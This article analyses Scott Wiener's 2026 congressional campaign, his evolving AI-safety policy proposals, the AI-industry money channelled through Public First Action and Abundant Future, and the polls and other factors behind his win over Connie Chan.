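By early September, Wiener was asking for a slower pace of AI development, which had not been in his platform. He joined Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech, who wrote an Illinois law requiring outside safety auditors, in a letter to the leading AI companies. Wiener's Senate office announced the letter in *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*. The legislators asked the companies to negotiate an agreement to pace the development of more powerful models until safety research catches up, with third parties verifying compliance. They cited the Hugging Face hack and OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra, the company's first model to reach the level of cybersecurity capability it classes as "critical."

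The agreement would have been voluntary, like the commitments that had prompted SB 1047. Outside verification would have made it harder for a company to break its commitments unnoticed, but nobody could have compelled a company to sign or stay in. The legislators said the agreement should not replace government action.

On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, issued a public warning that caused widespread alarm about AI companies "gambling with our lives." Pho (2026) reported in *Scott Wiener and Connie Chan both want to rein in AI* that the two campaigns' canvassers had to prepare for new conversations. A few months earlier, voters might have asked them only general questions about the candidates' positions on AI. The campaigns evidently now expected more pointed questions, though that is weak evidence of how many voters were thinking about AI.

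Wiener went further after he won. In the interview that MIT Technology Review published on November 9, he supported testing, audits, whistleblower protections and a "kill switch" requirement, according to Newsroom America. The kill switch requirement would bring back SB 1047's shutdown rule. He was reacting partly to a new METR report, which many readers took as evidence that Anthropic had achieved recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that makes their successors more capable. Wiener called the report "very concerning" and said that society could "sleepwalk into a disaster."

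At an Axios event on December 3, he asked Congress to take "very strong action" within its first 100 days. Lotz reported that he wanted to block recursive self-improvement until strong guardrails are in place, and perhaps permanently. He also wanted to cap the computing power companies use for research, development and training, and to steer it toward consumer products and safety research.

The December proposals would limit every leading lab, whether or not it met safety standards. Under the May platform Wiener ran on, a lab that met the standards could build models as powerful as it liked, and only a lab that repeatedly and willfully broke them risked a court order to stop. The December proposals bring Wiener closer to Chakrabarti, since the simplest way to enforce a cap on training would be to make companies get permission first.

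He had already called for a slower pace in the September letter, before voting ended, but voters who relied on his platform could not have known that he would also ask for a cap on computing power.

A block on recursive self-improvement would be hard to define. Newsroom America described recursive self-improvement as AI that "meaningfully contributes to its own advancement", which might include a chatbot that an engineer uses to debug training code. If Congress banned only systems that do all of the research themselves, the ban might come too late to matter. The cap has a similar problem because safety researchers also train and test models, so officials would need to distinguish their work from research that makes models more powerful.

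Wiener's objection to the data center moratorium also applies to a cap on training. If American companies would move construction abroad to escape a moratorium, they might move training abroad to escape a cap. He could reply that a cap is easier to enforce if the data centers are in the United States, which gives him a reason to oppose the moratorium and support the cap. But this reply doesn't address foreign developers. Critics of the moratorium worried that labs in countries such as China would overtake American ones, and a direct limit on training seems more likely to cause this than a pause in construction.

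### What a first-term member can do

Wiener will join a Democratic majority that appears ready to regulate AI comprehensively, but Pho cautioned that it is unclear how much influence a freshman will have. A new member can introduce bills, sign on to other members' bills, question witnesses and use press attention. Party leaders and committee chairs largely decide which bills get a vote, so Wiener can't make the House act within 100 days.

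Wiener hopes to join a select committee on AI if Democrats create one. His experience with two state bills would make him an obvious candidate, and a seat would give him a platform. But select committees usually investigate and make recommendations, while standing committees write the laws.

Wiener may have more success helping with a bill that a more senior member has already proposed. He told MIT Technology Review that he wanted a strong federal regulator and pointed to legislation by Ro Khanna. Working on that legislation would mean working with Khanna, who opposed SB 1047 and endorsed Chan.

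President Trump is a larger obstacle. He has called concern about catastrophic AI risk a "hoax", and a bill he vetoed would need a two-thirds vote in both houses to become law. Wiener described himself as "cautiously optimistic" about Congress, and said he had hoped it would act before the end of 2026, before he could have a vote there.

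## The dispute over AI-industry money and what decided the vote

On October 13, 2026, three weeks before the election, the Washington outlet Punchbowl News reported that Public First Action had put another $3 million behind Wiener. Public First Action is a nonprofit that favors AI regulation and gets much of its money from Anthropic. Zhou (2026) pointed out in *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift* that the gift may have been larger than all the money going to Chan's campaign. In a debate with Wiener that evening, Chan asked why voters should choose someone with millions of dollars of support from AI-backed groups.

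### Where the money came from

Anthropic announced a $20 million contribution to Public First Action in February, according to WYSU (2026), a public radio station. By November the company had given $40 million, according to Gage's *The AI factions* (2026), a guide to AI money in the midterms. Public First Action said at the end of June that it had raised more than $80 million in all, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), so Anthropic supplied at most about half of the group's money. As a nonprofit, the group doesn't have to name its donors, so outsiders can't tell whose money went to Wiener. Transformer, a publication sympathetic to the group's cause, objected to this kind of secrecy in *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*.

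The money reached the race through the super PAC Abundant Future. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, which draws on federal filings, shows that Public First Action gave the super PAC $3.5 million. Subtracting the October gift leaves about $500,000 that the group gave earlier.

*The Astroturf Network's Choice*, an article published on October 29 by The Phoenix Project, an advocacy group hostile to Wiener, says Abundant Future belongs to a network that wants to remove obstacles to building housing. Abundant Future's founders first used it to stop Chakrabarti, and it spent more than $800,000 attacking him before it turned to Chan. The article lists five technology executives and investors who gave to Abundant Future, including Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire, who gave $200,000. Public First Action gave more than eight times the five donors' combined $410,000.

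Public First Action has an affiliated super PAC for supporting Democrats, but in this race Public First Action gave to a group focused on housing. A super PAC's ads name the committee that paid for them but not its donors, so a San Francisco voter could have seen an ad that Anthropic had helped pay for without learning of its connection to AI.

### A super PAC is not a campaign

Newsroom America, summarizing MIT Technology Review, reported that Wiener's campaign received the money. If it had, the gift would have been illegal. Federal law limits an individual's donation to a candidate to $3,500 per election and bars corporations, including incorporated nonprofits like Public First Action, from giving to candidates. Those rules don't apply to gifts to a super PAC, because the candidate doesn't control its money.

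The rules separating candidates from super PACs are looser for door-to-door campaigning. In 2024 the Federal Election Commission allowed them to cooperate on canvassing, and a lawsuit is challenging that ruling, 48 Hills reported. A different super PAC, Families for an Affordable SF, spent more than $260,000 supporting Wiener by the end of March. Gazetteer SF's *Scott Wiener's super PAC is a dark-money mess* reported that this committee and the campaign paid some of the same people and planned their canvassing together. These reports don't concern Abundant Future, but they weaken the general defense that a candidate has nothing to do with the outside groups helping him.

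Wiener would have had more money than Chan even without the AI industry. By June 30 his campaign had raised more than $4.5 million and hers about $1.1 million, according to *Chan Gains Momentum, Trails Closely Behind Wiener In Race For Congress* (Maxwell, 2026). By late October his total was $5.7 million, more than twice hers according to the Phoenix Project. On the eve of the vote, *Connie Chan’s backers want one thing on Election Day* (Zhou, 2026) put Wiener's spending advantage at four to one. Outside groups' spending for Chan is harder to determine. Zhou's October comparison between the $3 million gift and Chan's campaign left out independent expenditures, so it may have understated the money on her side.

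### Leading the Future stayed out

The best-known AI money in the midterms came from Leading the Future, a super PAC network that opposes most state regulation of AI. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Transformer's tracker lists no spending by the network in Wiener's district.

Leading the Future could have afforded to oppose Wiener. By mid-October the network had spent $28.4 million and still had more than $20 million, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). That spending included $8.2 million against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act and lost his own race for Congress. But the network had little to gain from either candidate in San Francisco. Defeating Wiener would have elected Chan, who also wanted Congress to regulate AI and wanted to stop the construction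 of data centers.

### The argument over Wiener's independence

At the October 13 debate, Wiener said he was the "only candidate" who had actually regulated the AI industry (Zhou, 2026, *Scott Wiener, Connie Chan spar over AI at debate*). This claim was narrower than the one he made after the election, and easier to defend because Chan, a city supervisor, had no comparable law to cite. She asked in response how San Franciscans could trust him to "regulate AI with integrity, and not just placate the industry."

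Her question rests on the argument that companies support politicians who will suit them, so an AI company's money behind Wiener gives voters reason to doubt that he will regulate the industry independently. The Phoenix Project goes further, claiming that the industry went looking for a friendly senator to write weak legislation and that SB 53 was a "slap on the wrist." Chakrabarti had made a similar charge in the primary. New India Abroad quoted him as saying that Wiener had worked with the AI lobby to water down California's rules and that "As his reward, he gets a huge super PAC."

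Anthropic's money helped Wiener, but it passed through two organizations, and nobody outside them knows how much of the $3.5 million was Anthropic's. The idea that companies back whoever suits them is harder to apply here, because companies that only wanted lenient lawmakers would have used Leading the Future, which spent nothing on Wiener. Public First Action wants more regulation. Anthropic may fund it because the company believes advanced AI is dangerous, because it expects to do well under rules it already follows, or for both reasons.

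A 2025 press release from Wiener's California State Senate office partly supports the critics' argument. It said that SB 53 turned the voluntary commitments of several AI developers into law to create "a level playing field." Such a law requires little change from Anthropic and forces its rivals to behave similarly. But it does little to keep out new competitors, since most of its duties apply only to large companies.

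Wiener replied that Public First Action was backing him for his record of regulating AI, according to Newsroom America. He exaggerated that record by claiming to be the first, but he wrote both of his bills before the money arrived. That timing is a good answer to anyone who thinks the money bought the bills. It is a weaker answer to Chakrabarti, who described the money as a reward, and it doesn't address Chan's worry about what Wiener will do next.

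The Phoenix Project also treats all of Wiener's technology donors as one interest. Some had reasons to support him that were unrelated to AI. The Intercept (2026) reported that he opposed a one-time state tax on billionaires and a San Francisco tax on the city's wealthiest businesses. Technology money also helped him long before he wrote an AI bill. In 2016 the investor Ron Conway was behind a committee that spent more than $173,000 on ads against Wiener's opponent for the state Senate, according to an earlier article by The Phoenix Project. Conway later gave to Leading the Future, a donation that a spokesman said he now regrets.

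### What the companies wanted from the two bills

OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, which doesn't fit the claim that the AI industry was looking for a friendly legislator. Anthropic said in July 2024 that it would support the bill only with changes, and objected above all to letting the state enforce safety standards before any harm had occurred. Wiener's amendments that August partly met this objection. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. The company endorsed SB 53 outright in September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it.

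Wiener's August concessions support the critics' case better than anything the Phoenix Project cites, because he changed the bill to meet objections from Anthropic, whose money later helped him. But he was also trying to win over Newsom, and the amended bill was still much stricter than SB 53. If Anthropic had joined the rest of the industry in opposing the bill, it could have gotten a much weaker one.

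Since then Wiener has asked for much more than SB 53, the only one of the two bills that Anthropic fully endorsed. His May platform included minimum safety standards and court orders to halt development. In September he asked the leading companies to agree to slow down. Public First Action gave the $3 million about a month later, which would be odd timing if its donors wanted a lenient regulator.

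Anthropic would also be among the companies most affected by the cap on computing power that Wiener proposed after the election, and the report that had alarmed him was about Anthropic's own progress. His proposal is only moderate evidence against the claim that he does what the company wants, because a cap might suit a lab that is already ahead, and a new member risks little by proposing something that Congress is unlikely to pass soon. A vote for a bill that Anthropic is lobbying against would be stronger evidence, but he can't cast one until January.

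The candidates did little to clear this up for voters. That month they also argued on stage about the San Francisco Public Press's coverage of AI, and the paper was unhappy with how both handled it. The facts "got lost in the exchange," according to the headline of Stoll's *Our AI Reporting Reached the Congressional Candidate Debates* (2026).

### Polls and the result

Wiener's AI record could have helped him by persuading voters, or by attracting money that was spent persuading them on other issues. Polls provide evidence on both possibilities, but campaigns and interest groups paid for several of those polls.

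| Date (2026) | Poll or vote | Wiener | Chan |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 3–8 | Data for Progress, for Chakrabarti's campaign | 33% | 13% |
| June 2 | Primary | 40.7% | 29.7% |
| July | Lake Research Partners, for Chan's campaign | 45% | 40% |
| July | Poll for a committee backing a housing measure | 39% | 38% |
| October | Independent poll of the district | 47% | 41% |
| November 3 | General election, when Chan conceded | 55.5% | 44.5% |

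The April poll put Saikat Chakrabarti second with 28%, according to his campaign's *New Poll Shows CA-11 Race Neck and Neck* (2026). The pollsters interviewed 537 likely primary voters, all in English. SFist (2026) pointed out that this left out the many Chinese San Franciscans who don't speak English. That may partly explain why Chan did so much better in June, though Pelosi also endorsed her in between.

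*Polls put Wiener ahead of Chan* (Zhou, 2026) reported that Wiener led 51% to 44%, still within the margin of error, when the October pollsters pressed undecided voters to choose. Zhou thought Chinese speakers might again lift Chan above her poll numbers, but she finished only half a point above her 44%, while Wiener finished 4.5 points above his 51%. Either the remaining undecided voters went heavily to him or the poll had underestimated his support.

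Wiener beat Chan by 11 points in both June and November. The chatbot, the disclosure of the Hugging Face hack, Coxon's warning and most of Public First Action's money came between the two votes. Chakrabarti also endorsed Chan. If everyone who voted for Wiener or Chan in June chose the same candidate in November, the remaining voters split almost exactly in half between them. A large effect from AI therefore seems unlikely, but the money could have offset votes Wiener lost over the chatbot or to Chakrabarti's endorsement. The June and November electorates also differed.

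### How much AI mattered to voters

According to Gage, 56% of those who answered NBC's national exit poll called AI and data centers a major factor, or even a crucial one, in deciding how to vote. This result offers little evidence about San Francisco. The question combined two subjects on which the candidates had different strengths. Voters worried about catastrophic risks had a reason to choose Wiener, while those angry about data centers had a reason to choose Chan. Both candidates promised regulation, so a voter could care a great deal about AI and still choose between them for other reasons.

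The October poll gives better local evidence. Only 6% of respondents had a very favorable opinion of the major technology companies, a quarter had a very unfavorable one, and half supported a moratorium on data centers. These figures almost certainly describe the district. The Phoenix Project attributed the poll to the University of Southern California and called its respondents "the state's voters," but its article links to the same document that Mission Local reported as a poll of this race.

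The Phoenix Project thought this hostility explained why Wiener wasn't further ahead. He then won comfortably with money from technology executives, while openly opposing a moratorium. AI money evidently did not hurt him enough to make him lose, and the data center issue did not win Chan the race.

Elsewhere, the Democrats that Public First Action's network supported won, and most of the Republicans it supported lost. Gage cautioned that it is hard to separate the effect of AI money from a national swing in which Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. That swing could not have helped Wiener, who was running against another Democrat. It also could not have helped Angela Gonzales-Torres, who unseated Representative Jimmy Gomez, a fellow Democrat, in Los Angeles after super PACs favoring AI safety spent about $1 million supporting her. But two wins are too few to show that the money worked,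 since both candidates may have been strong without it. Transformer's analysis after the election concluded that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

### Other explanations

Wiener started with a large advantage in name recognition. His state Senate district includes all of San Francisco, and he had represented it for almost ten years, while Chan represented one of the city's 11 supervisorial districts. He was leading the field in April, before he published his technology platform.

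Housing probably divided the candidates most clearly. Ballotpedia's *Two Democratic candidates running in the general election* (2026) presented the contest as a choice between opposing housing policies, and Zhou wrote that a Wiener victory would vindicate his support for building more housing. Wiener's campaign evidently also thought the issue would sway voters. When the July polls showed a close race, his spokesman didn't mention AI but predicted that Chan would lose support once people learned that she had spent her career "making housing unaffordable."

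The war in Gaza hurt Wiener with some voters on the left. In June, pro-Palestinian protesters confronted him as he left the Trans March, and his campaign reported a rise in donations after a video of the incident spread. The dispute may have cost him votes while bringing in money, but it can't easily explain why he won. Pelosi's endorsement probably helped Chan reach the general election, where both candidates competed hard for Chinese American voters. *Wiener Targets Chan’s District as Chinese American Voters Become Key* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Wiener campaigned in the Richmond, the district Chan represents.

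If Wiener's AI record affected the result, it most plausibly did so through money. Public First Action's $3.5 million equaled about 60% of what his own campaign had raised, and he probably would not have received it if he had never written an AI bill. But the money would have decided the election only if it won over more than one voter in 20 who would otherwise have chosen Chan. Advertising rarely moves that many people when both candidates are well known by the end of the race. Chakrabarti spent about $5 million of his own money and finished third, behind Chan, whose campaign had raised about $1.1 million by the end of June.
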